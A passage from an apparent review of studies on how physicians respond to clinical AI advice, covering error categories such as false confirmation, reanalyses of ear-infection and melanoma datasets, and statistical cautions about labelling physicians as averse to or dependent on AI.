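*Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026), a second intensive-care study, found that AI can influence physicians even when they don't follow its advice. The participants were 25 fellows, who are qualified physicians training in a specialty. Each fellow planned treatment for four complex sepsis patients, using AI for three of them. The researchers built seven displays from eight kinds of information, which they called reasoning cues. These included a patient's unusual features, a risk score, the treatments other clinicians had given similar patients, and a recommended plan.

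The researchers coded individual hypotheses, doubts and plans rather than assigning each physician to a group. For each one, they noted which cue the physician had been looking at. They identified eleven patterns of influence from the resulting 544 codes. The table groups the patterns by their effect on the physician's thinking.

| Effect on the physician's thinking | Patterns |
|---|---|
| Raises or unsettles a plan | Considering alternatives, inspiration, second-guessing |
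| Changes the assessment of the patient | Resolving contradictions, uncertainty calibration |
| Leads to agreement, disagreement or a compromise | Confirmation, acceptance, justified rejection, adaptation |
| Helps to compare plans | Plan preference, acknowledging equipoise (accepting that no option is clearly better) |

Confirmation appears in both this list and the COPD study, and adaptation resembles the negotiation pattern from 2023. Several of the others have no counterpart in the COPD experiment, where the AI offered only a single answer. For example, one display showed that a patient had a history of heart valve disease, which might make extra fluid dangerous. Four of the five physicians who saw this looked for other signs of heart trouble and decided that the old problem had resolved. They then felt able to give more fluid, although the AI's data supported giving less. These physicians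 would seem to have rejected the AI if judged by their agreement with it, but it had prompted the check that made them more willing to give fluid.

Disagreeing with the AI could also be productive. The AI suggested giving one patient neither fluids nor vasopressors. A physician who thought this was wrong began listing reasons the patient needed a vasopressor, and while doing so thought of a possible diagnosis, kidney failure caused by liver disease. As in self-justification, the physician was defending an existing view, but here the defence produced a new idea. The researchers could not say whether the idea was correct because there was no known right answer.

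The study also provides evidence that physicians do not always report how AI influenced them. For one patient, every AI display mentioned diuretics, which remove excess fluid from the body. Twelve of the 19 physicians who saw one of these displays considered giving diuretics, compared with one of the six who had no AI. Nine of the twelve prescribed them. The physicians gave differing accounts of the AI's part in the decision, but the researchers saw the same link between reading the word and considering the drug. With only six physicians in the comparison group, the difference could be due to chance. If the difference is real, mentioning an option can be enough to make a physician consider it.

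Sivaraman and colleagues asked participants to explain their reasoning as if a trainee were shadowing them. This demands more than voicing passing thoughts, so it may have made their reasoning more orderly than it would be on a night shift. The fellows were early in their careers, and the researchers caution that more experienced physicians might respond differently to the same cues.

### Experience and language models

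*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) compared junior and senior clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics. The juniors used the AI to structure and speed up their analysis, while the seniors spent extra time verifying and criticising its output. The juniors relied on the AI more, as the COPD novices did, but the seniors engaged with it, whereas many of the experienced radiologists had ignored AI advice. The software may explain this difference, because the copilot offered an interactive account of its reasoning that experts could examine, while the COPD advice was a single line.

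Physicians who use language models describe working more independently. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, trainee general practitioners in Germany told interviewers that they usually worked out possible diagnoses themselves, then asked a language model to check them or suggest others. "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded," one said. These accounts resemble active consideration, but people can report only the influences they have noticed. The physicians who considered diuretics after seeing them on a screen might have described their reasoning the same way.

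Physicians who use a chatbot decide what information to give it before they have any advice to accept or reject. *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots* combined interviews with chat logs from two randomised trials and found four approaches. Some physicians pasted in the whole case, some pasted in parts of it, some wrote their own summary, and some typed short queries as they would into a search engine. Pasting the whole case and typing short queries were the most common. None of the four approaches was associated with higher diagnostic scores. The researchers suggest that how physicians interpret the chatbot's answer may matter more than how much of the case they give it.

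## Sorting errors by whether the physician, the AI or both were wrong

Coding transcripts is slow and depends on the coder's judgment. A simpler analysis needs only four facts about each case: the physician's initial judgment, the AI's advice, the final decision and the correct answer. In *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration*, a doctoral thesis of five papers, Rosenbacke (2025) names three errors that researchers can identify from these facts.

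Each error is named for whether the AI disagrees with the physician ("conflict") or agrees ("confirmation"), and whether the AI is right ("true") or wrong ("false"). In a true conflict error, the physician keeps a wrong answer although the AI is right. In a false conflict error, the physician gives up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. In a false confirmation error, both agree on a wrong answer, so the error stands. The first two errors are the same as under-reliance and over-reliance. The name "false confirmation" is more useful because researchers disagree on what to call an error that the physician and the AI share.

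To apply the scheme, a researcher gives each case a row in a spreadsheet and records the physician's initial diagnosis, the AI's advice and the physician's final diagnosis, in that order, using 1 for disease and 0 for no disease. Suppose the patient has the disease. A row of 0, 1, 0 is a true conflict error, because the physician rejected correct advice. A row of 1, 0, 0 is a false conflict error, because the physician dropped a correct diagnosis to follow wrong advice. A row of 0, 0, 0 is a false confirmation error, because the AI's advice matched the physician's wrong diagnosis. The researcher then counts the rows of each type.

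Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024), replying to a comment by Rosenbacke and two colleagues, add a true confirmation error, in which the physician and the AI are both right but the physician switches to a wrong answer. They also want researchers to count the four outcomes in which the physician ends up right, because a count of errors does not show how many chances there were to make them. This gives eight outcomes, and the lung cancer study *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* has since used them all.

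### Eleven physicians and ten children

Rosenbacke tried the scheme on 11 physicians from three Swedish hospitals. They were given ten children from an earlier vaccination trial, all of whom had had an ear infection before the age of six months. The physicians predicted whether each child would go on to have recurrent infections, defined as four or more by the end of the trial. Seven of the ten did.

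The physicians saw seven facts about each child: the number of earlier infections, vaccination, breastfeeding, whether a parent smoked, the number of siblings, how many of them were in daycare, and family history. They ranked these facts by importance and judged all ten children without AI. They could change their answers after seeing the AI's predictions, and again after seeing a bar chart of how much weight the AI gave each fact on average. The physicians thought aloud throughout and made 110 judgments at each of the three stages, or 330 in all.

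The AI was right about only six of the ten children. The physicians did not know this and were instructed to assume that the algorithm had been validated and met national guidelines.

The physicians gave 55 right answers without AI, 58 with it and 63 after seeing the chart. The rise from 55 to 58 could easily be due to chance, but the rise from 55 to 63 was statistically significant. The thesis lists every answer, so readers can sort them by the physician's first and last answers.

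| First answer | AI | Last answer | Name of the error | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | | 34 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | True confirmation error | 1 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | | 18 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | True conflict error | 13 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | | 10 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | False conflict error | 10 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | False confirmation error | 23 |

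The AI's advice helped physicians correct 18 answers, but they also changed 10 right answers to wrong ones. The overall gain of eight answers doesn't show how many changed in each direction.

### Whether false confirmation made up two-thirds of the errors

False confirmation accounted for 23 of the 47 errors in the table, or 49 percent. Rosenbacke counts 29, or 62 percent, but reports the share as over two-thirds.

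The two counts differ by six answers. In these cases the physician started with the right answer and switched to the AI's wrong one before seeing the chart. Rosenbacke counts them as false confirmation because the physician and the AI agreed at the last stage. Judged by the first answer, though, they are false conflict errors, because the AI's advice had led the physician to abandon a right answer one stage earlier. Anyone using the scheme in a study with several stages has to decide beforehand which answer counts as the initial judgment.

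False confirmation is still the largest group on either count, but its size owes a lot to the design. If the physician and the AI make mistakes independently, the share of cases in which both are wrong is

(1 − AI's accuracy) × (1 − physician's accuracy)

The formula gives 20 percent for an AI that is right 60 percent of the time and physicians who are right 50 percent of the time. In the study, both were initially wrong in 24 of 110 cases, or 22 percent. Rosenbacke deliberately chose a low accuracy for the AI to see how physicians deal with bad advice. If the AI were right 90 percent of the time, the formula would give 5 percent for the same physicians.

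The counts also depend heavily on two of the ten children. Child 5 accounts for 9 of the 23 false confirmation errors, and child 9 for 8 of the 13 true conflict errors. Two other children could have produced quite different proportions.

### The melanoma data

A much larger dataset comes from Chanda and colleagues, who built an AI that tells melanoma from harmless moles and explains its answers in terms that dermatologists use. 109 clinicians diagnosed the same lesions three times, at least two weeks apart: without AI, with its diagnosis, and with its diagnosis and explanation. Rosenbacke, who puts the total at 4,512 diagnoses, reanalysed them with Melhus and Stuckler in a comment in *Nature Communications*. Wies and colleagues replied for the original team with a full set of counts. The table compares the clinicians' unaided diagnoses with those they made after seeing the AI's diagnosis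 and explanation.

| First diagnosis | AI | Last diagnosis | All 109 clinicians | 15 most accurate | 20 least accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 795 | 145 | 99 |
| Right | Right | Wrong (true confirmation error) | 58 | 8 | 4 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 199 | 7 | 52 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong (true conflict error) | 160 | 6 | 52 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 82 | 14 | 18 |
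| Right | Wrong | Wrong (false conflict error) | 64 | 12 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 19 | 1 | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong (false confirmation error) | 131 | 12 | 37 |

Clinicians corrected 199 diagnoses when the AI was right and gave up 64 correct ones when it was wrong, so new false conflict errors cancelled about a third of the gain. These counts do not support the claim in the thesis abstract that such errors cancelled most of the improvement. Later in the thesis, Rosenbacke himself compares a gain of 13 percent of diagnoses with a loss of 4 percent.

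"Most" is defensible only if one counts the 58 true confirmation errors, which his three categories leave out. With these included, clinicians made 122 harmful changes and 218 helpful ones. But bad advice cannot explain those 58 errors, because the AI had agreed with the correct diagnosis. Wies and colleagues suggest that unrealistic explanations put clinicians off. Clinicians may also have simply judged a difficult mole differently when they looked at it again after two weeks. If so, some of the other changes had nothing to do with the AI either.

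False confirmation made up 32 percent of the remaining errors, and true conflict errors made up 39 percent. This ranking differs from the one in the ear-infection study, but the AI here was more accurate, at about 80 percent.

Even so, clinicians and the AI were both initially wrong in 150 cases, while the formula predicts about 100 if their mistakes were independent. Wies and colleagues call the two sides' correctness independent because clinicians gave their first diagnosis without seeing the AI's advice. The advice therefore couldn't have influenced that diagnosis, but both can still misdiagnose the same mole if its appearance is misleading.

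### Did the AI make the best clinicians worse?

The 15 most accurate clinicians made 26 mistakes without AI and 38 when it gave them advice with explanations. They made 12 false conflict errors and corrected 7 mistakes when the AI was right. Wies and colleagues confirm this finding. The thesis abstract describes these clinicians as the most experienced, but the researchers selected them by accuracy. Wies and colleagues say only that accuracy might be related to years of experience or to the number of lesions a clinician sees each week.

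The 15 top clinicians were selected by their scores on about 14 lesions each, so some probably qualified partly by luck, and the group's scores would tend to fall on a second reading with or without AI. The least accurate clinicians would tend to improve for the same reason. The top group gave up a correct diagnosis in 20 cases. In 8 of these, the AI had agreed with the correct diagnosis, so the change looks more like inconsistency than deference. A fairer test would select the best clinicians using one set of lesions and measure the AI's effect on another.

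The two teams disagree about the 20 least accurate clinicians. Rosenbacke and colleagues wrote that AI helped "stamp out" their true conflict errors. Wies and colleagues replied that these clinicians kept their wrong diagnosis in 52 of 104 true conflicts (50 percent), compared with 45 percent for the whole group. Both observations are correct. The weakest clinicians gained the most because they started with more mistakes that the AI could correct, but they were no better than others at accepting the correction.

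The clinicians also rated their trust in each piece of explained advice from 1 to 10. Rosenbacke found that when they disagreed with the AI but rated their trust above 8, they switched to its answer in 86 percent of cases where it was right and 91 percent where it was wrong. When they rated their trust below 4, they switched in 16 percent of cases where it was right and 6 percent where it was wrong. The ratings may partly reflect the decision to switch or not, since a clinician who has just accepted advice is likely to say they trust it.

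### How far the AI causes a false confirmation

In all 23 false confirmation errors in the ear-infection study, the physician was wrong before seeing the AI's prediction. The outcome in these cases was therefore no worse than if the physician had stopped after the first answer. Rosenbacke accepts that such errors would probably have happened without the AI.

He worries that agreement stops physicians from looking again. A physician with doubts might otherwise reread the notes, order a test or ask a colleague, and some of those checks would catch the mistake. The AI does harm by preventing those corrections. Suppose physicians who took a second look without AI would have corrected 5 of the 24 answers on which both were wrong. When the AI agreed with them, they corrected one. The AI would then be responsible for four of the 23 remaining errors, and the other 19 would have happened anyway.

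Neither study can provide the real figure, because neither had a group that reconsidered its answers without any advice. The ear-infection study was also limited because physicians could only reread the same seven facts, not examine the child or order a test. A hospital physician has more ways to check a diagnosis, so the AI's agreement with a wrong one could do more harm there if it discourages checking.

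*AI and XAI second opinion*, a 2024 paper by Rosenbacke and three colleagues, reports simulations in which false confirmation lowers accuracy "to between 5% and 30%". The thesis explains this range more clearly as the share of all diagnoses on which the physician and the AI would both be wrong, calculated by multiplying their error rates as in the formula above. Physicians could make most of these mistakes without any AI.

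### From errors to mental shortcuts

Rosenbacke wants to replace the labels "averse" and "appreciative" with the mental shortcuts (heuristics) that lead physicians to reject or accept advice. His two accounts of the same interviews emphasise different shortcuts. The abstract of *Heuristics and Errors in XAI-Augmented Clinical Decision-Making* (Rosenbacke, 2024) stresses false confirmation and a "mere exposure effect". In psychology, the latter usually means liking something because one has met it before, but here it means trusting advice more because it comes with an explanation, regardless of the explanation's content. The thesis summary instead lists the two main shortcuts as commitment bias (clinging to a decision already made) and confirmation bias (here, no longer looking for information once the AI agrees).

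The counts fit the thesis summary better. Only five right answers became wrong after physicians saw the chart, four of them following wrong advice from the AI, while ten wrong answers became right. Six other right answers had already become wrong at an earlier stage, when the AI gave no explanation, so the AI could mislead an unsure physician without one. By comparison, physicians kept a wrong answer despite correct advice in 13 errors, and the AI agreed with their mistake in 23. The body of the conference paper also discusses commitment bias, so the two accounts differ mainly in emphasis.

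It is also uncertain whether the chart itself changed anyone's mind, because physicians always saw it last, after they had seen each case twice and knew that the AI disagreed with some of their answers. Looking again was probably not enough by itself, since they changed only 2 of the 74 answers on which they agreed with the AI at that point, compared with 13 of the 36 on which they disagreed. But those 13 changes could be due to the chart or just to more time to think about a disagreement. Showing some physicians a meaningless chart would help to separate the two. Rosenbacke did not do this, although he cites an experiment by Eiband and colleagues in which empty explanations produced about as much trust as real ones.

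### Why a wrong answer is weak evidence of a bias

The argument for commitment bias is based on how often physicians kept their first answer. When they first saw the AI's predictions, they kept it in 71 percent of conflicts in which the AI was right and 70 percent of those in which it was wrong. Rosenbacke takes this as a sign of habit, since physicians who reasoned about each case should have changed their answer more often when the AI was right than when it was wrong.

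But physicians would show the same pattern if they could not tell from the facts in front of them who was right. Children 7 and 9 differed in only one of the seven facts, a family history of ear infections, which child 7 had and child 9 did not. The AI predicted recurrent infections for child 9 but not for child 7, the opposite of what a physician would expect, and both children went on to have them. Nine of the 11 physicians had judged child 9 safe, and eight of them never changed their minds. One pointed out that the child had no family history and said, "I still don't understand." It is sensible to reject a prediction that seems to contradict the AI's own stated reasons, even if the prediction turns out to be right. Yet most of the errors that count as evidence of commitment bias were about child 9.

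The same doubt about confirmation bias applies to Child 5, who was unvaccinated and not breastfed, and had six siblings and a parent who smoked. Nine physicians and the AI predicted recurrent infections, but the child did not develop them. The nine may have reasoned well about a child who happened to stay healthy.

Keeping an answer that the AI shares is usually reasonable. In the melanoma data, clinicians who initially agreed with the AI were right in 853 of 1,003 cases. With only two possible answers, a clinician who changed a diagnosis after the AI agreed would have to believe that both were probably wrong. One physician in the ear-infection study came closer to a real mistake in reasoning by treating agreement as proof: "I don't change anything where I was right from the beginning." Even so, confirmation bias usually means seeking out or favouring evidence for what one already believes,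 and Rosenbacke acknowledges that what he saw was closer to passive acceptance.

The interviews are better evidence of shortcuts than the errors are, because physicians sometimes gave their reasons. One ranked family history highly after mentioning that he and his son had had ear trouble. Another doubted its importance because their child had ear infections and nobody else in the family did. Both were judging by the example that came most easily to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. But these remarks came from only 11 people, and the conference paper does not claim to show that any particular shortcut caused an error. Experiments that vary whether physicians answer before seeing the advice, such as the heart-sound study, are a better test of commitment bias.

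### Whether agreement with the AI should settle the matter

Kempt and Nagel proposed in 2022 that AI could serve as a second opinion under a "rule of disagreement". If the AI agrees with the physician, no further step is needed, but if it differs substantially, another human must give an opinion. According to Rosenbacke, Jongsma and Sand replied that people and AI can be wrong whether or not they agree, so the burden of proof is the same in both cases and a second human opinion is needed either way.

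*AI and XAI second opinion* argues that agreement between the physician and the AI is not sufficient, but it does not require consulting another human every time. The thesis says that the response should depend on the risk to the patient and the accuracy of the AI. The paper recommends that physicians decide before consulting the AI, that software remind them that both could be wrong, and that they examine the AI's explanation critically. The physicians in the ear-infection study gave their own answers before seeing the AI's, as the paper recommends, but false confirmation was still their most common error.

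Agreement between a physician and an AI is worth less the more often both are wrong, and that rate varies widely. Among cases on which they agreed, both were wrong in about 3 percent in the earlier example of 1,000 cases, 15 percent in the melanoma data and 41 percent in the ear-infection study. Kempt and Nagel's rule looks sensible when the rate is 3 percent, but it looks reckless when the rate is 41 percent. A hospital could estimate its own rate by having specialists review a random sample of cases on which its physicians and its AI agreed.

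Jongsma and Sand's stricter policy would have required another clinician to review all 1,508 cases in the melanoma data, compared with 505 under the rule of disagreement. About one in seven of the additional cases contained a mistake. Reviewing them may be worth the effort for a cancer that can kill, but not for a minor complaint.

A second opinion would also work only if the second person caught the mistake. For child 5, a physician who was wrong and asked another participant at random would have heard the same wrong answer eight times out of ten. A colleague can confirm a wrong diagnosis as easily as an AI can, especially when both have the same information. New information, such as another test, would often be a better safeguard than another opinion.

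Reminders are a cheaper option. Rosenbacke suggests testing a prompt that asks physicians who agree with the AI, "Are you sure that both are not wrong?", though he recognises that it might lead some of them to abandon a right answer. That risk should be taken seriously because, in the melanoma data, clinicians corrected 19 mistakes and introduced 58 when they changed a diagnosis that matched the AI's.

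## Checking whether a pattern is real and whether it belongs to the person

Suppose a hospital wants to train physicians according to how they respond to AI, teaching those who ignore the advice to consider it and those who favour the AI to recheck the scan. This makes sense only if the patterns exist outside the transcripts in which researchers found them, and if a physician who ignored the AI last month will probably do so again next month. A proposed pattern should therefore pass four checks: a second coder also finds it, the same physician shows it again on new cases, it predicts decisions that the researchers did not use to find it, and it occurs more often than expected by chance.

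### Agreement between coders

Two coders can agree often by luck, especially when one label is much more common than the others. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two coders read transcripts of 100 conflicts and note where the physician re-examined both their own answer and the AI's. The first coder finds this in 20 transcripts and the second in 30, including 15 of the first coder's 20. Both find it absent from 65, so they agree on 80 percent. Coders who assigned labels at random, at the same rates, would agree on 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 62 percent. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.62) ÷ (1 − 0.62), or 0.47. Most of the 80 percent agreement comes from transcripts in which neither coder saw the pattern. The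 coders agree on only 15 of the 35 transcripts in which at least one of them saw it.

Researchers can also use kappa to compare two readings by the same physician. In *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation*, the kappa between radiologists' first and second readings was 0.584 with AI and 0.573 without it. Physicians evidently change some answers on a second reading whether or not they use AI, and the clinicians in the melanoma study may have done the same.

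### How many "types" chance produces

Suppose every physician sees ten conflicts with the AI and has a 50 percent chance of switching to its answer in each one. The probability of switching at most twice is (1 + 10 + 45) ÷ 1,024, or 5.5 percent, and the probability of switching at least eight times is the same. In a study of 100 such physicians, a researcher would find about five or six who seem to resist AI and about five or six who seem to defer to it, and might look for traits that explain the difference, even though it arose by chance.

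The result depends on how often people switch overall. When dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* were wrong and the AI's advice was correct, they switched to it only 10 percent of the time. If every dermatologist had this same rate and ten such chances, about 35 percent of them would never switch, by chance, and would look averse to AI advice.

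In the chest X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues, 38 of the 138 radiologists accepted both pieces of wrong advice and 39 rejected both. The researchers called these groups "susceptible" and "critical". If all 138 had been equally likely to accept wrong advice, about 34 would have been labelled susceptible and 35 critical by chance. Among the 127 other physicians, 53 were susceptible and 22 critical, compared with about 49 and 18 expected by chance. Some physicians may really be more susceptible than others, since the counts were slightly higher than expected among both radiologists and other physicians, but most of those with either label could have got it by chance.

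Real differences are hard to measure with so few cases. Suppose physicians' long-run switch rates average 50 percent, with a standard deviation of 10 points. With ten conflicts each, chance adds a standard deviation of about 15 points, and real differences between physicians account for only 29 percent of the variance in the observed rates. The best estimate of the long-run rate for a physician who switched in eight of ten conflicts is 59 percent rather than 80. Statisticians call this correction shrinkage. Each physician would have to face about 96 conflicts for real differences to account for 80 percent of the variance. If physicians and the AI disagreed in 26 percent of cases, as in the earlier example, that would take about 370 cases per physician.

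A more direct check is to calculate each physician's switch rate on one set of cases and see whether it predicts their rate on another, preferably on a different day. Among the coin-tossing physicians, it would not. This check is especially important for the labels from think-aloud studies, because some of them include the outcome. A physician who "ignores the AI" has by definition kept the first diagnosis, so the label should be tested on whether it predicts the physician's next decision.

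### Sorting physicians into groups

Researchers often look for types with cluster analysis, which groups people by similarity. They describe each physician by several numbers, such as the switch rate when the AI is right, the switch rate when it is wrong and the time spent on the advice. In the hierarchical version, a computer program merges the two most similar physicians into a group, then the next most similar pair of physicians or groups, until everyone is in one group. The researchers then choose which stage of the merging to use, which determines the number of groups. The procedure would produce groups even from the coin-tossers.

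Latent class analysis instead assumes that people belong to hidden classes, each with its own probability of every response. Suppose there are two equally large classes, one that switches in 80 percent of conflicts and one that switches in 20 percent. Each switch multiplies the odds that a physician belongs to the first class by four, and each refusal divides them by four. After seven switches and three refusals, the odds are therefore 4⁴, or 256 to 1. But this near-certainty depends on there being only two kinds of physician. If switch rates vary smoothly around 50 percent, the same physician is only somewhat above average.

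Researchers choose the number of classes by comparing models on scores such as the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, which improve with closer fit to the data and worsen with complexity. *Health interoperability across phenotypes of family physician practices*, which grouped family physicians by their practices and record software, used four classes because more would barely have improved the scores. *Heterogeneity in AI attitudes, anxiety, and acceptance among psychology students* also considered class sizes and whether the classes made sense. These judgments are reasonable, but two teams could make them differently with the same data.

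Most groupings of clinicians are based on attitudes, which predict behaviour poorly, and the number of types varies between studies. *AI and clinicians growing together* reports three types among 215 clinicians, and *Digital Health Technology Adoption Among Chinese Physicians* reports five. In *Receptiveness of physicians towards artificial intelligence-driven drug prescription*, Zhang, Qi and colleagues (2026) found two types, "optimists" and "pragmatists", among 2,708 physicians in China. According to their protocol, *Factors Affecting the Receptiveness of Chinese Internists and Surgeons*, one of the team's main hypotheses from the start was that physicians fall into distinct types.

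Zhang and colleagues tested how stable their types were by repeating the analysis on 1,000 random redraws of their respondents, a technique called bootstrapping. Optimists made up 50.1 percent of the original sample but averaged 64.5 percent across the redraws, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points, so many physicians near the boundary must have changed type depending on who else was in the sample. The types also differed less than their names suggest, since 82 percent of optimists and 75 percent of pragmatists expected to be ready for drug-prescribing AI within five years.

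Grouping people by what they do avoids the gap between attitude and behaviour, but it doesn't reveal their reasons. *Offloading Score* (2026) sorted users of AI coding tools into three clusters by how much they relied on the tools and how well they recalled what they had built. The researchers interviewed two low-reliance users, and both said they hadn't known how to use the tool effectively. A physician who rarely uses AI may likewise be unfamiliar with it rather than averse to it.

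Among studies of clinicians, *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) comes closest to grouping people by behaviour. The researchers ranked 153 radiologists by how often they hovered over the image behind an AI alert for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The quarter who hovered least (8 percent of alerts) and the quarter who hovered most (45 percent) both agreed with about 81 percent of the AI's positive findings, while the second-highest quarter agreed with 91 percent. The researchers suggest that those who hovered least bypass the alerts and those who hovered most vet them. If so, opposite habits can produce the same agreement rate, though hovering is only a rough sign of vetting.

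They also found that some radiologists rejected half of the AI's positive findings and others rejected almost none. Part of this variation must be due to chance. The median radiologist reads 5.4 of these scans a month and would see only about seven positive findings a year. If every radiologist rejected positive findings at the average rate of 16 percent, 30 percent of those who saw seven a year would reject none, and 9 percent would reject at least three.

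### Modelling the decision itself

Another approach is to model how a single decision unfolds. Evidence accumulation models treat a choice as a race. Someone who sees an X-ray with the advice "fractured" and has to agree or disagree gathers evidence for both answers at once. The evidence for each answer grows at its own speed, called the drift. The person gives whichever answer first reaches the threshold, which is the amount of evidence the person requires. A person who is inclined to agree from the outset starts closer to that threshold. In a simple version:

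response time = distance to threshold ÷ drift + time to see the image and press the button

With a distance of 4 units to the threshold, a drift of 4 units per second and 0.2 seconds for seeing and pressing, the answer takes 1.2 seconds. Either raising the distance to 5 or lowering the drift to 3.2 increases this to 1.45 seconds, so response time alone can't show whether a person is cautious or finds the evidence weak. Researchers therefore fit the model to choices and response times together, because a higher threshold makes mistakes rarer and a lower drift towards the right answer makes them more common.

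van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, applied such a model in two experiments with 46 people each. Participants saw X-rays of limbs and pressed a key to agree or disagree with advice on whether a bone was broken. In one half of the session, the advice supposedly came from an AI. In the other half, it supposedly came from other participants (Experiment 1) or trained radiologists (Experiment 2). About two-thirds of the advice was right in the first experiment and 60 percent in the second.

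People took longer to respond to AI advice than to advice from other people, by 90 milliseconds in Experiment 1 and 47 milliseconds in Experiment 2. In the model, this delay comes from a higher threshold rather than a lower drift. In Experiment 1, the estimated distance to the threshold for agreeing with correct advice was 3.90 for the AI and 3.51 for other people, with a drift of 4.01 for both. The extra distance therefore adds (3.90 − 3.51) ÷ 4.01, or about 0.1 seconds, close to the measured delay. The researchers interpret the higher threshold as caution, which they see as the mechanism behind algorithm aversion.

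Caution seems a fairer description than aversion. People needed more evidence to agree with the AI and, in most comparisons, also to disagree with it, so this threshold applies to both answers, unlike the one in signal detection theory. In Experiment 1, they agreed with the AI as often as with other people. In Experiment 2, they agreed with it less often only when the advice correctly said that a bone was not broken (88 percent, against 92 percent for radiologists). The evidence for a higher threshold was also weaker in Experiment 2, where the probability that the threshold was higher for the AI ranged from 31 to 83 percent depending on the type of decision (50 percent would mean no evidence either way). A general inclination to agree with advice had an effect 5 to 30 times larger than the label did.

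The researchers recruited members of the public online, so the result does not carry over directly to physicians. The participants judged the easiest fractures in the collection, with messages urging them to hurry. A radiologist can spend minutes on a scan, return to the same area and order another test, which a model of one quick, steady race does not describe. Physicians' training could also change the drift as well as the threshold. The method could still be useful for studying physicians. If researchers estimated each physician's threshold from one set of quick readings and it predicted that physician's behaviour on another set, that would be evidence of a stable trait.

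### Who gains from AI, and whether experience predicts it

The most thorough search for stable differences among physicians used the chest X-ray data in which radiologists had neglected the AI's evidence. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) analysed 140 of those radiologists. They measured each radiologist's error, with and without AI, as the distance between the radiologist's probabilities and the experts' verdict on a 100-point scale. The effect of AI ranged from increasing a radiologist's error by 1.3 points to reducing it by 1.4. Unaided errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points, so these effects were large enough to change how some radiologists ranked against their peers.

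Yu and colleagues used years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools to try to predict which radiologists would gain from AI. Those predicted to gain more improved by 0.07 points, and the others by 0.09. Skill was little better as a predictor. At first, radiologists seemed to gain about 0.36 points more for every extra point of unaided error. But, like the least accurate clinicians in the melanoma study, some had probably been unlucky without AI and would have improved anyway. When the researchers measured unaided error on one set of patients and the gain on another, the relationship was no longer statistically significant.

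A later analysis, *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026), partly qualifies this. It used all 227 radiologists and also considered calibration, meaning how closely a radiologist's average confidence matches their accuracy. Suppose two radiologists are both right 90 percent of the time, but one is 91 percent confident on average and the other 98 percent. Martin found that radiologists like the first tended to gain more from AI. This makes sense, because someone who knows when they are unsure can better judge when to use advice. Among equally well-calibrated radiologists, the less accurate ones gained more.

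The associations are weak, however. A difference of one standard deviation in calibration was associated with an extra gain of about half a percentage point in accuracy. The result was not statistically significant in a subsample of 140 radiologists, or when Martin used two other measures of how well confidence matched accuracy. Calibration is a good candidate for testing on new radiologists, but a hospital could not yet use it to decide who should get AI.

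Other studies suggest that experience does matter when the advice is wrong. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) in brain scans. When the AI marked something harmless, 7 of 30 ratings by inexperienced readers were "unremarkable", compared with 19 of 30 without AI. For very experienced readers, the figure was 19 of 30 with or without AI. The mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues also suggests that experience matters, although *Augmentation or erosion?* stresses that it reduced the effect of wrong advice without removing it.

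These findings are compatible with Yu's. Experienced radiologists may be better at resisting wrong advice but also reject more correct advice, as those in the COPD experiment did. Their average gain from AI could then be the same as everyone else's. Experience could therefore predict how someone responds to an AI error without predicting whether AI helps them overall.

### Junior and senior clinicians in nephrology and obstetrics

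*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* treats the difference between its junior and senior clinicians as a difference between two styles, "cognitive scaffolding" and "adversarial verification". Sixteen clinicians each assessed ten patients, five with the AI and five without. They estimated the risk of death within a year for patients on dialysis, or of premature birth for women expecting more than one baby.

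The behavioural evidence comes from screen recordings of nine seniors and three juniors. Seniors hovered over points on the patient's risk curve more often than juniors did (an average of 2.1 times, against 0.6) and moved more often between the patient's history and current values (1.7 against 0.4). Both differences were statistically significant. Seniors took 132 seconds per patient with the AI and 114 without it, and juniors took 75 with it and 111 without it, but these differences could be due to chance.

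Three people are too few to establish how juniors behave, and they may not all have been junior. The researchers define juniors as having at most five years' experience. But according to the list of participants, only one of the eight clinicians at the hospital all three came from met that definition. The other two were probably nurses with more than ten years' experience, in which case the comparison is partly between nurses and physicians.

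Hovering is also ambiguous, because a senior who inspects the curve may be challenging the AI or may just find the chart hard to read. Several participants complained that the chart was cluttered. In the interviews, a chief physician described comparing the AI's logic with her own, which supports the first reading. Two researchers coded these interviews independently and then merged their themes in discussion. This is a normal way to interpret interviews, but it doesn't show whether an outsider would find the same two styles. The two styles are plausible, but so far they describe one session with a few people, none of whom came back weeks later to assess new patients.

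### Persons, cases and encounters

The evidence that the case matters is stronger. In Yu's data, radiologists improved by 0.7 points when the AI's prediction was within 20 points of the experts' verdict and got 16.8 points worse when it was more than 80 points off. Individual radiologists' average gains and losses stayed within 1.5 points. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of the case, because averaging over hundreds of predictions evens out each radiologist's largest gains and losses, and the AI was rarely more than 80 points off. But Gaube and colleagues also found large differences between cases. Physicians did fairly well on one X-ray whatever the advice. Wrong advice did much more harm on two others, where the abnormality was behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, places that readers often overlook.

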